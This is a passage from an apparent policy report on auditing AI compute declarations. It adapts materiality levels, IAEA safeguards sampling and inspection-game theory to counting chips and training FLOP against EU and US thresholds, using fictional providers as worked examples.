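A percentage threshold suits emissions fairly well, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever company emits it, and regulators mostly want a reliable total across all companies. But under the European Commission's definition, a misstatement below the threshold is also material if it could affect how the authority treats the report. In a separate emissions regulation of December 2025, the European Commission (2025) tells verifiers to consider the size and nature of an error as well as the percentage.

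### What percentages would allow for compute

In a very large stock of chips, a percentage error can represent more than enough chips to cross a legal threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s are needed to exceed 12 million TPP. The table compares this number with the errors that the two emissions percentages would allow.

| H100s declared | 5% of them | 2% of them |
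|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 (0.7 times the 758) | 200 (0.3 times) |
| 100,000 | 5,000 (6.6 times) | 2,000 (2.6 times) |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 (66 times) | 20,000 (26 times) |

With a 5% materiality level, an error of 758 chips is material only if the provider declares fewer than about 15,000 chips. The largest providers, whose chips would be easiest to lose track of, would therefore get the most lenient audits.

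The same problem arises with FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed performs:

100,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Five per cent of this is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the operator could leave out an entire training run above the EU threshold and still receive a clean opinion. At 2%, the operator could leave out about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But if the declaration covered a year instead of 90 days, 2% would be about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

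The level would have to be about 0.8% to keep a full year's allowance below 10^25 FLOP, or 0.08% for a provider with ten times as many chips. A regulator that kept adjusting the percentage this way would in effect be using a fixed quantity.

An error limit set as a percentage can also require too much precision from small providers. If a developer declares 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model, a 5% error is 10^23 FLOP, yet the true total could be four times the declared one without passing the EU threshold.

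### A fixed dangerous quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around a fixed amount of each material, called the "significant quantity". Its Safeguards Glossary defines this as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium.

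These amounts do not grow with the size of a plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity is 0.1% of its stock. A 5% materiality level would let 400 kg, or 50 significant quantities, go missing.

The IAEA's significant quantity allows for material lost during manufacture and is not a sharp physical limit. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* criticises the common description of it as the minimum needed for a device. A regulator could likewise adopt 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, as its fixed quantity for chips without claiming that the danger begins at exactly that number.

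The IAEA also considers how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components, which helps determine how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. AI chips need no such conversion, but they take time to perform a large amount of computation. 750 H100s would need about thirteen months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so an annual audit that reliably found a loss of that size would catch it shortly before the chips could have trained a model above the threshold.

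The main weakness of a fixed quantity for chips is that policy rather than physics determines it. According to the National Law Review, a US rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that and applies to computing power provided to customers rather than chips shipped to them. A regulator that used such a figure to define materiality would have to revise it whenever the policy changed.

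It would also have to express the quantity in TPP rather than chips. Just 223 B300s exceed 12 million TPP, and Nvidia sells them in racks of 72 with about 3.9 million TPP per rack, so miscounting one rack is an error of about a third of the threshold. Exporters' monthly reports to BIS would already support a calculation in TPP, since they include both TPP and quantity, according to the National Law Review.

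### Distance from a legal threshold

Materiality can also be the distance between the declared value and the nearest legal threshold:

smallest error that changes the result = |threshold − declared value|

If a data centre declares that it provides 100 H100s to a Chinese customer, it would take 658 undeclared chips to pass 12 million TPP. If it declares 740, it would take only 18. The error needed to pass the threshold depends on how many chips the data centre declares for that customer, not on the data centre's total size.

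Northlake's total is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP above the threshold, so it would have to fall by almost half for the model to leave the high-impact class. But if Northlake had declared a utilisation of 20% instead of 40%, a true figure of 21% would put the model over the threshold. The auditor would then need very accurate utilisation records.

Some tests in US law depend on shares rather than totals. Holland & Knight explain that BIS reads an older control as applying when a company from a listed country is the main remote user of a data centre, using more than 50% of its computing power. Suppose a data centre declares 1,000 H100s, of which 490 serve one Chinese company. Those 490 chips are below 12 million TPP, but if 21 of the chips declared as serving other customers did not exist, the company's share would be 490 out of 979, or just over 50%. Overstating the total by about 2% would then change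 whether the control appeared to apply, even though the data centre had counted the Chinese company's chips correctly.

This approach does not work when a declared value is very close to a threshold. At 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, an error of 0.1% would be material, and no auditor could measure utilisation that precisely. The auditor should then report that the evidence does not show which side of the threshold the model is on. The auditor must also recalculate the distance to the threshold if it learns during the audit that Northlake trained a model for three more weeks after submitting the declaration, much as financial auditors must revise materiality when new information would have led them to a different figure.

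Distance from a threshold also cannot be the only rule, because an unexplained cluster may belong to no declared model. Auditors could use either the fixed quantity or the distance, whichever is smaller. Under the Financial Reporting Council's standard, auditors similarly set lower levels for items that users watch closely, such as executive pay and dealings with related parties. For a data centre, the obvious candidate for a lower level is the number of chips serving companies from listed countries.

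### The European 30% margin

The EU gives a percentage margin of error for training compute, but for a different purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow providers to estimate training compute by any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for example before training has finished. Providers should also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

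Suppose a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP. With a 30% margin, the true value could be from 5.6 × 10^24 to 10.4 × 10^24, so the model could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. The same is true of any reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. Northlake's 1.9 × 10^25 is above this range, so even a value 30% lower would exceed the threshold.

The 30% margin describes how accurate a provider's estimate should be. It is not a materiality level, which would set the size of error that an auditor or the Commission could overlook. The legal threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, with no allowance on either side. If an auditor used 30% as the materiality level, a provider could train a model with 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, declare 8 × 10^24, and receive a clean opinion even though the declaration put the model in the wrong class.

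Read literally, the wording would let a provider with exact logs showing a total of 1.03 × 10^25 report 8 × 10^24, because the true total is within 30% of the reported figure. This would defeat the purpose of the margin, which is to allow for difficulty in estimating compute. It would also be risky, because the guidelines are not binding and the Commission can fine providers for misleading answers to its requests. An auditor should therefore check that the provider used its best estimate for each input before considering how much uncertainty remains.

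Better measurement would settle most of these cases. If the finished run's logs reduced the uncertainty to 5%, a measured total of 8 × 10^24 would mean a true total of at most 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Only measured totals between about 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 would remain in doubt. A regulator could accept 30% uncertainty in a notification made before training ends and ask for a more precise figure afterwards.

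### Materiality bands

An auditor needs to know whether an error is material and what to do about it. The bands in the table are invented for illustration. They apply to any difference that remains between a declaration and the auditor's evidence after allowing for measurement uncertainty.

| Response | Unexplained computation | Unexplained H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore, but record | Up to 10^23 FLOP | Up to 7 |
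| Ask the provider to explain | 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | 8 to 75 |
| Require a correction | 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 76 to 378 |
| Report to the authority | Above 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 379 or more |

The boundaries are 1%, 10% and 50% of the EU and US thresholds. The lowest boundary for computation, 10^23 FLOP, has some basis in policy, because the European Commission uses that figure as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The highest is only half the threshold, to leave room for errors the auditor has not found.

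If a declared value is close to a threshold, the auditor would apply the same percentages to the remaining distance. A model declared at 8 × 10^24 FLOP is 2 × 10^24 below the 10^25 threshold, so the auditor would report an unexplained difference above 10^24. The "ignore" band would end at 2 × 10^22, which is 0.25% of the declared total. If utilisation is uncertain by 5%, the auditor could not detect differences that small, so only the upper bands would be useful in practice.

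These bands apply only to differences in a count. If an auditor establishes that even one chip went to a user without a required licence, the auditor should report it as a possible offence.

### Small errors that add up

Suppose a provider has 60 data centres, and each has seven fewer H100s than declared. Each shortfall is in the "ignore" band, but together they come to 420 chips, or about 6.6 million TPP, which is enough for a report to the authority. The bands therefore have to apply to the total across all sites as well as to each site, so the auditor should record even the differences it ignores.

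The direction of the errors can also help identify their cause. If each site were equally likely to be seven chips over or seven short, the errors would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical net difference of about 7 × √60, or 54 chips. Sixty random miscounts would almost never all fall in the same direction, so a consistent shortfall suggests a faulty counting method or deliberate undercounting.

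However, auditors should be careful about letting errors cancel out. A surplus of seven chips in Finland does not explain a shortage of seven in Johor unless the serial numbers show that the same chips moved. Similarly, an operator could overstate how much compute one training job used to hide another job that it never logged.

Nuclear inspectors call this problem protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. According to the IAEA, a state can hide these removals in "material unaccounted for", the gap between the recorded and the measured stock, or in the difference between what a shipper says it sent and what the receiver says arrived. A chip seller's invoices and a data centre's delivery records could differ in the same way.

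The length of the accounting period also matters. If an auditor of the 100,000-chip data centre ignored up to 10^23 FLOP every day, about 3% of the day's work, the operator could hide 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, almost enough to reach the EU threshold. If the total of missing chips were reset to zero each year, a provider could lose 378 H100s annually and pass 12 million TPP in the third year without the auditor having to report it. Missing chips should therefore stay in the total until someone explains where they went.

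### Deliberate small errors

A dishonest provider that knew the bands could keep every false entry just below a boundary. Adding up the errors would limit how much it could hide, but the auditor should also treat a deliberate error differently from an honest one of the same size. Under the Financial Reporting Council's standard, an auditor may judge an error material because of its circumstances, even if it is below the materiality level. For example, a provider that deletes a few hours of job logs gives the auditor reason to doubt the rest of its logs.

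In the illustrative scheme, an auditor would report any deliberate falsification to the authority, whatever its size. Intent is hard to prove because a data centre manager can plausibly blame a wrong serial number on a typing mistake. Patterns may be more useful than individual errors. In the Gujarat trial, many of the false pollution readings were just below the legal limit. An auditor who found that 50 of 60 sites were short by six or seven chips, but none by eight or nine, would have a similar reason for suspicion.

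The Financial Reporting Council accepts that auditors cannot practicably design tests to find every error that could be material because of its nature rather than its size. A reporting rule for deliberate errors therefore mainly determines what auditors do after they find one, and does little to help them find one.

### Training runs and sites split below a threshold

Splitting is harder to catch with any system of bands, because every number in the declaration may be correct. Suppose a developer does two training runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and declares them as separate models, both below the EU threshold. If the second run started from the weights (the adjustable numbers in a model) that the first produced, the European Commission's guidelines require the developer to add the compute from both runs. The second model's total is then 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the high-impact class.

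An auditor who compared each run with its own logs would find no error. To catch the problem, the auditor would have to ask where each model's starting weights came from and, if the declaration didn't link them to the earlier run that produced them, treat that whole run as omitted. The bands would then work as intended, because an omission of 6 × 10^24 FLOP is large enough to report.

The Commission's guidelines allow developers to split some computation between models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one. The developer does not have to count the computation used to train the existing model, although it must usually count the computation used to generate non-public training data. A developer could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a first model and 8 × 10^24 on a distilled one, including data generation, and truthfully declare both below the threshold. An auditor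 could only confirm that the figures followed the rules. To make the combined total count, the Commission would have to change the counting rule.

The US rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, which Katten describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A mistake about whether two sites are linked could change the legal result even if the chip count is correct, so an auditor should check the link as carefully as the count.

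### Whether to publish the bands

Publishing the bands would help readers understand what an opinion covers. Financial auditors assume that their readers know they audit accounts only to a level of materiality. Few readers of a compute declaration would know this, and some might take a clean opinion to mean that every chip was accounted for if the level weren't published. Publication would also stop an auditor from quietly choosing a generous level to please the provider that pays it, and let the authority compare audits of different providers.

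The drawback of publishing an "ignore" band is that dishonest providers would learn how much they could take from each site without being questioned. A provider might also treat the band as an allowance and argue that the authority had accepted errors of that size in advance.

The IAEA publishes its significant quantities in a glossary. It does not publish its plans for individual states, which include how often and how intensively inspectors check each activity.

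A similar division would probably suit compute audits. Authorities could publish the level at which an error becomes material and the rules for adding up small errors. This would reveal little to a dishonest provider, because the level would follow from thresholds already in the law. Auditors could keep the lower bands, the tolerances for individual tests and the choice of sites confidential.

Providers might still work out the lower bands over several audits by noticing which differences led to questions. Auditors could make this harder by investigating a few of the smallest differences at random, so that any error might be checked.

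## How many chips, sites or jobs must be checked

Counting every chip in a large data centre at every audit would be slow and costly, so auditors check a sample. The sample size depends on the smallest loss that matters. If an authority sets this at 750 H100s, roughly the 12 million TPP in the American rule, the auditor can calculate how many chips to check for a chosen chance of detecting a loss of that size.

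### The chance of finding a missing chip

For example, a storeroom might be missing two of the ten chips it should hold. An auditor picks three serial numbers at random from the inventory and asks to see those chips. The auditor overlooks the loss only if both missing chips are among the seven not picked. The chance of this is 7/10 for the first missing chip and then 6/9 for the second, or 47% for both. The three checks therefore have a 53% chance of revealing the loss.

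In general, let N be the number of items on the list, d the number that are bad and n the number the auditor checks. The chance that a random sample misses every bad item is a product of d fractions:

(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

When the list is much longer than the number of bad items, all these fractions are close to the first one, and the product is close to (1 − n/N)^d. The auditor sets this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solves for n:

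n = N(1 − b^(1/d)), rounded up

Nuclear inspectors use the same formula, which the IAEA (2022) gives in its glossary. For a 95% chance of detecting 750 missing chips among 100,000, it gives:

100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/750)) = 398.6, or 399 checks

The approximation slightly overestimates the number of checks needed. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* found that an exact calculation never saves more than three checks in the cases that matter for nuclear safeguards. The table shows the formula's results for 750 missing chips.

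| Chance of detection | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 30 | 298 |
| 50% | 10 | 93 | 924 |
| 90% | 31 | 307 | 3,066 |
| 95% | 40 | 399 | 3,987 |

Because the auditor is looking for a fixed number of missing chips, each row requires checking the same share of the chips, about 0.4% for 95% detection. A provider with ten times as many chips therefore needs ten times as many checks. If the authority cared only about losses of 5% or more, about 59 checks would give 95% detection for any of the three providers, but the largest could lose almost 50,000 chips before the auditor had a 95% chance of noticing.

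The formula works only if the auditor draws the sample at random. If ten of the 512 chips that the fictional Tarn Systems sent to Johor were missing, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have about a 72% chance of discovering at least one missing chip, but might discover none if Tarn chose the 60. The sample also has to come from a list, called the sampling frame, and a chip or site missing from that list cannot be selected.

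### Inspectors who miss what they see

An auditor may select a false item and fail to recognise it. The IAEA distinguishes between the probability of selecting a bad item and the probability of identifying it as bad, and the detection probability combines the two. If an inspector recognises a false item with probability q, the sample has to grow accordingly:

n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d)) ÷ q

An inspector who recognises a false item only half the time would have to check 798 of the 100,000 chips instead of 399.

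More checks help much less if the same trick works every time. Suppose an operator has replaced 750 H100s with older chips and copied the original labels onto them. An inspector who only scans labels would accept every replacement, even after scanning all 100,000 chips. The inspector would need a test that doesn't rely on the label, such as opening the server or timing a calculation on the chip.

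Imperfect checks are also a bigger problem when there is only one thing to find. If one data centre among 200 is bad and a visit has a 50% chance of exposing it, visiting all 200 once gives only a 50% chance of finding it. To do better, the auditor would have to revisit sites or inspect them more thoroughly.

### One bad site among many

Auditors have to travel to the chips they check, and missing chips may well be concentrated at one site, for example when one operator resells several racks. Suppose a provider has one million chips spread evenly over 200 sites, and 750 are missing from one site. A random sample of 3,987 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including a missing chip, but it would include about 20 chips per site, so the auditor would have to visit all 200.

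To save on travel, the auditor might choose 20 sites at random and check 200 chips at each. The total number of checks would be about the same, but the chance of visiting the bad site would be only 10%. The auditor is now sampling sites rather than chips, so N is 200 and d is 1:

200 × (1 − 0.05) = 190 visits for 95% detection

The formula gives 91 visits for five bad sites and 52 for ten, provided each visit is thorough enough to expose the problem. A dishonest provider that expects auditors to visit only some sites therefore has a reason to concentrate its losses at a few sites.

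Losses concentrated at one site are easier to find once the auditor is there. If a site is missing 750 of its 5,000 chips, or 15%, then 19 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the provider instead took 75 chips from each of ten such sites, the auditor would need 196 checks at any one of them for the same chance. To catch concentrated losses, an auditor should therefore check a few chips at many sites. Catching scattered losses requires visiting fewer sites but checking more chips at each.

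Plant-health inspectors have a similar problem, because pests in a shipment are often clustered. The international standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* gives a separate method for clustered pests, based on the beta-binomial distribution. To use it for chips, an auditor would need a rough estimate of how strongly losses cluster, and the public record on diverted chips is probably too limited to provide one.

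### Chips and jobs of different sizes

The basic formula also assumes that all items are the same size. This assumption is rarely quite true even of nuclear material, as Jaech and Donoho (1989) note in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, and it can be badly wrong for chips.

Suppose a data centre declares 90,000 H100s and 10,000 B300s. Exceeding 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s but only 223 B300s. If the auditor used the average TPP of all 100,000 chips, the threshold would be 611 missing chips, and the formula would give 490 checks. An operator who removed only B300s would then face a 67% chance of detection instead of 95%. A dishonest operator might well do this. The IAEA-related study *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* similarly models an operator who empties as few containers as possible.

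In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the items into groups, called strata, and draws a separate sample from each. Here the formula gives 355 checks among the H100s and 134 among the B300s, 489 in total. If an operator takes half the TPP from each group, about 379 H100s and 112 B300s, each sample has a 22% chance of missing its part of the loss, but the chance that both miss is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%. The IAEA (1982) shows in a technical manual that the combined chance stays at about 5% however the operator divides the loss, as long as the auditor treats one bad item in any group as a detection.

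Sampling in proportion to size gives almost the same result without separate groups. The auditor can imagine the data centre's declared TPP as a line on which each chip has a length equal to its TPP, then pick random points on the line and check the chip at each point. A B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so the auditor is 3.4 times as likely to pick it. Missing chips worth 12 million TPP take up about 0.6% of the line, whichever model they are, so 489 random points have a 95% chance of landing on at least one.

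This method is even more useful for jobs, because one training run can use more computation than thousands of small experiments combined. The data centre with 100,000 H100s performed about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Suppose its log lists 5,000 jobs, and one of them is a training run of 10^25 FLOP listed as routine work for customers. If the auditor picked 91 jobs at random, the chance of including that run would be under 2%. If the chance of picking each job were instead proportional to its computation, 91 picks would include the run with a probability of 95%, because it makes up 3.3% of all the computation. The auditor would still have to recognise the job as training.

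The chance of picking a run depends on its declared size. If the operator logged the same run at a hundredth of its true size, the chance would fall to about 3%, and if the operator left it out of the log, the chance would be zero. Sampling in proportion to size therefore works well against false descriptions and overstated amounts, but poorly against understated ones. An auditor worried about understatement should also draw some small jobs at random, or start from records that the operator did not write.

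### From list to floor and from floor to list

An auditor needs to look on the floor for chips picked from the list to find missing chips, and to look up chips picked from the floor in the list to find unlisted ones. In a hall with 100,000 listed chips and 750 unlisted ones, looking up about 402 chips picked at random from the floor would give a 95% chance of finding at least one unlisted chip. The auditor would need almost the same sample size to find a missing chip if 750 of the 100,000 listed chips were missing.

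*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could look for both missing and unlisted chips under a hypothetical international agreement. To find missing chips, they would choose serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask the operator for access to those chips. To find unlisted chips, they would count the chips in server rooms, read some of the serial numbers, and search areas that supposedly contain no chips. The proposal adapts methods from nuclear inspections, but nobody has yet tried the full system on chips.

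Random selection is harder from the floor than from a list, because the auditor first needs a way to give every machine a chance of being picked. An auditor who walked around and picked machines would probably choose the ones easiest to reach. One option is to number the rack positions on a floor plan and draw from those numbers. This works only if the plan shows every room, so Baker would have inspectors also check the building's layout.

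Operators could also move chips during an audit. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the exits of rooms they have not yet searched, and that storage sites keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on. Without that minimum, a site could always claim that the chips an inspector asked for had just left. A provider with several sites might show the same chips twice, which auditors could prevent by visiting those sites on the same day.

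### Risk-based sampling

In risk-based sampling, the auditor more often checks the items that seem more likely to be wrong. A data centre might count as high-risk because it changed owners recently, cannot name its customers or uses too little electricity for the chips it declares. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers among ten ways to detect violations. All three could also help an auditor choose which sites to visit.

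If an auditor can visit 60 of 200 sites, uniform sampling gives each site a 30% chance of a visit. If the auditor considers 20 sites high-risk and visits all of them, 40 visits remain for the other 180, and the chance of a visit at each of those falls to 22%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how good the risk ratings are. Let h be the chance that a single bad site is among the 20 high-risk ones. The chance of visiting it is then:

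h + (1 − h) × 0.22

If the ratings are no better than guesswork, h is 10%, because the group contains a tenth of the sites, and the chance is 30%, the same as under uniform sampling. If h is 50%, the chance rises to 61%. If a dishonest provider knows which signs the auditor looks for and avoids them all, h is zero and the chance falls to 22%.

The 40 random visits protect the auditor in that last case. If all 60 visits went to sites with high risk scores, a provider that learned how to get a low score could cheat with no chance of a visit.

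Random visits to ordinary sites also test the risk ratings. An auditor who visits only high-risk sites will find violations only there, which will seem to confirm the ratings even if they are wrong. If 40 random visits to the 180 ordinary sites find no violations, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 12 of those sites are bad, assuming that a visit reliably exposes a bad site. Three bad sites among the 40 would mean that the ratings are missing something important.

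An auditor who chooses sites at random can draw conclusions about the sites nobody visited. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* classifies selective or targeted sampling as non-statistical. An auditor who picks 20 of 200 sites because they are unusual, and finds nothing there, learns little about the other 180.

An auditor can combine risk ratings with the earlier methods, for example by dividing sites into three risk groups and drawing a random sample from each. The auditor should record a site's chance of selection in each group and adjust for it when estimating the overall error rate. Otherwise the many visits to risky sites would make the provider look worse than it is.

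### Inspection games and deterrence

A high chance of detecting violations is expensive to achieve, but a lower chance can still deter them if the penalty is large enough. Game theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on inspections. In their models, called inspection games, an inspector with limited resources checks someone who could gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses of these models in arms control, auditing and environmental protection.

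Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine. If the fare were €3 and the fine €60, someone who cared only about money would be indifferent when inspectors checked 5% of trips, and would buy a ticket if they checked more. In general, a penalty deters if:

detection probability × penalty > gain

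Suppose a provider could gain $20 million by secretly reselling 750 of its 100,000 chips. With a penalty of $25 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80%, which would take 215 random checks. With a penalty of $400 million, it would only have to exceed 5%, which would take about seven. If the penalty were below $20 million, even checking every chip would not deter the provider.

This version assumes that the provider keeps its gain after the auditor catches it. In his model of arms control, Avenhaus assumes that a violator who is caught gets only the penalty. The condition then becomes:

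detection probability × penalty > (1 − detection probability) × gain

If a violator stands to gain $20 million, but would lose that gain and pay a $25 million penalty if caught, a detection probability above 44% would be enough to deter the violation. Authorities can therefore make audits more effective by confiscating the proceeds of a violation as well as imposing a fine.

The Munich example also shows how predictable checks can fail. In the model, fines should just cover the cost of inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. A data centre that learns of an audit a week ahead could likewise hide violations before the auditors arrive. Baker recommends visits at random times and at short notice, partly to prevent this.

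False alarms make deterrence harder. They can occur when a chip is away for repair or an inspector misreads a serial number. If honest providers then face costly investigations, they gain less by staying honest. Avenhaus finds that when false alarms are possible and the inspector can choose not to check at all, some cheating remains in equilibrium. If nobody cheated, checking would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop, and cheating would become worthwhile again.

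In a version of the model where the inspector always checks and credibly announces in advance how strict the tests will be, the inspected party instead obeys the rule. An authority auditing compute could similarly commit publicly to a minimum detection probability for each audit while keeping its choice of sites secret.

Avenhaus also considers when to inspect. If a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, and the penalty exceeds what a violator could gain in a whole year, visits during the year are not needed for deterrence and only add false alarms. They are useful if a violation becomes much more valuable the longer it goes undetected, or if evidence might disappear. For example, an operator may delete the logs of a training run before the year-end inspection, although a missing chip will usually still be missing.

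For companies, the penalty is probably the weakest part of the theory. A provider will compare its gain with the penalty it expects to pay, not the legal maximum. If only half of detected violations led to a penalty, the detection probability would have to double to deter violations equally well. Some buyers of diverted chips may also have the backing of a government that would gladly pay a fine to get the hardware. Auditors also still have to find honest mistakes, which penalties don't prevent.

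### How nuclear inspectors set sample sizes

The IAEA has used these methods for decades. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the stated aims of the agency's safeguards include deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". An advisory group of technical experts had to set numbers for this, including a significant quantity of material, an acceptable risk of detection and an acceptable rate of false alarms.

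An inspector first divides a plant's nuclear material into strata of similar items, such as drums of powder or fuel rods. The inspector then divides the significant quantity by the average amount in each item to get d, the smallest number of items an operator would have to empty to remove that much. Finally, the inspector chooses a detection probability and applies the formula. The IAEA glossary lists three common levels: 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). With 750 chips missing from 100,000, these levels would require 30, 93 and 307 checks.

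The low level, a 20% chance of detection, can be enough to deter someone who faces a severe penalty. The IAEA also uses seals, cameras and other measures, so it rarely relies on a sample alone.

The 1982 manual works through an example for a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel. One stratum has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 1,500 kg. An operator would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so the formula gives 470 checks. Across all seven strata, the plant has 67,730 items and the inspectors check 994. If an operator spreads the loss over five strata, as in one scenario, the checks in each stratum have at least a 30% chance of missing it, but the chance that all five miss it is only 4.4%.

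The manual also compares the formula with a game in which the operator chooses where to steal and the inspector tries to minimise the operator's best chance of success. The game gives 479 checks for the first stratum instead of 470, 477 instead of 475 for the second, and the same numbers as the formula for the other five. The simple formula therefore works well against an operator who plans around it, at least when inspectors recognise every bad item.

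An operator could also take a little from many containers. To detect this, the IAEA's inspectors take slower, more precise measurements on a smaller sample. In the manual's example, the quick test might miss a loss of up to 4 kg per container, a fifth of the contents. An operator taking 4 kg at a time would have to tamper with 375 containers to obtain 1,500 kg, so 96 precise measurements are enough for a 95% chance of detection. The agency calls a plan "nested" if it divides the sample among two or three methods in this way.

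The same approach would suit servers that hold eight chips each. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 12,500 of these servers. If an operator removed 750 chips by taking whole servers, 94 servers would be missing, and 393 quick checks would probably find a gap. If the operator instead took one chip from each of 750 servers, a quick check might miss the loss, but the auditor would need to open only 50 servers for a 95% chance of finding one with a chip missing. This assumes that the quick check reliably detects when a server has lost two or more chips, perhaps from its power use. If it detected only completely missing servers, an operator could take seven chips from each of 108 servers, and the auditor would have to open 342 servers for the same chance of finding one.

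The IAEA's glossary also describes follow-up samples, which inspectors calculate after the first sample reveals a problem. A compute auditor would need to plan for similar follow-up samples, because one missing chip shows that a list is wrong but not how wrong it is.

### Finding one violation and estimating the total

A sample designed to find at least one missing chip gives a poor estimate of how many are missing. If an auditor checks 399 of 100,000 chips and three are missing, the best estimate for the whole data centre is:

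3 ÷ 399 × 100,000 ≈ 750 missing chips

But with so few findings, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 2,200. Under the illustrative materiality bands, 150 would require a correction, while 2,200 would require a report to the authority.

To estimate a loss of 750 chips to within 75, with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to check about 34,000 chips, 85 times as many as are needed to detect the loss. Recounting the affected halls in full would probably be easier.

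If none of the 399 sampled chips is missing, the auditor has good evidence against a loss of 750 or more, but not against smaller losses. If 75 chips were missing, an auditor who checked 399 would find none of the losses about 74% of the time. The auditor should therefore report the size of loss the sample was likely to detect, rather than say that no chips are missing.

Nuclear inspectors use two kinds of test. An attributes test checks something with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a seal is intact. In a variables test, the inspector measures an amount and compares it with the declared one. The IAEA then uses the differences found in the sample to estimate the total discrepancy for the whole stratum (the group of similar items from which the sample was drawn).

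A few hundred checks can reveal a great deal about whether chips are present, because each check has a yes-or-no answer. Utilisation and running time are amounts, and Northlake's declared total could be far too low even if all 8,000 chips were where it said. To check that total, an auditor would need a variables test, with enough measurements to estimate the size of the error as well as detect it.

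## Testing a declared amount of compute

An auditor can use hardware records, or the size of the model and the amount of training data, to estimate how much computation a training run used. Suppose for now that all these records are genuine.

### Estimating from the hardware

The guidelines of the European Commission give this formula for the hardware method:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak speed the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

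Suppose Northlake trains a second, smaller model on 4,000 H100s over 60 days and logs a utilisation of 40%:

4,000 chips × 5,184,000 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. The model crosses the threshold at about 48.8% utilisation. The auditor can check the number of chips against delivery records, the time against rental bills, and the peak speed against Nvidia's data sheet, but the utilisation figure comes from Northlake's own logs.

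Typical utilisation rates do not show whether Northlake's model is over the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation in language model training at 20% to 60%. At those rates, Northlake's model would have used between 4.1 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would put the model over the threshold.

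To test the logged average, the auditor can sample the readings behind it. The run used 4,000 chips for 1,440 hours, or 5.76 million chip-hours. If hourly readings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 384 independent readings would give the average to within one point with 95% confidence, which is precise enough to tell 40% from 48.8%.

But the readings have to come from many different hours. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), every step of a training run waits for the slowest chip, so readings from 384 chips in the same hour would probably be similar and reveal little about the rest of the run. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of logs for each chip, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. Averages may be sensible for a declaration, but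 an auditor would still need access to the individual readings.

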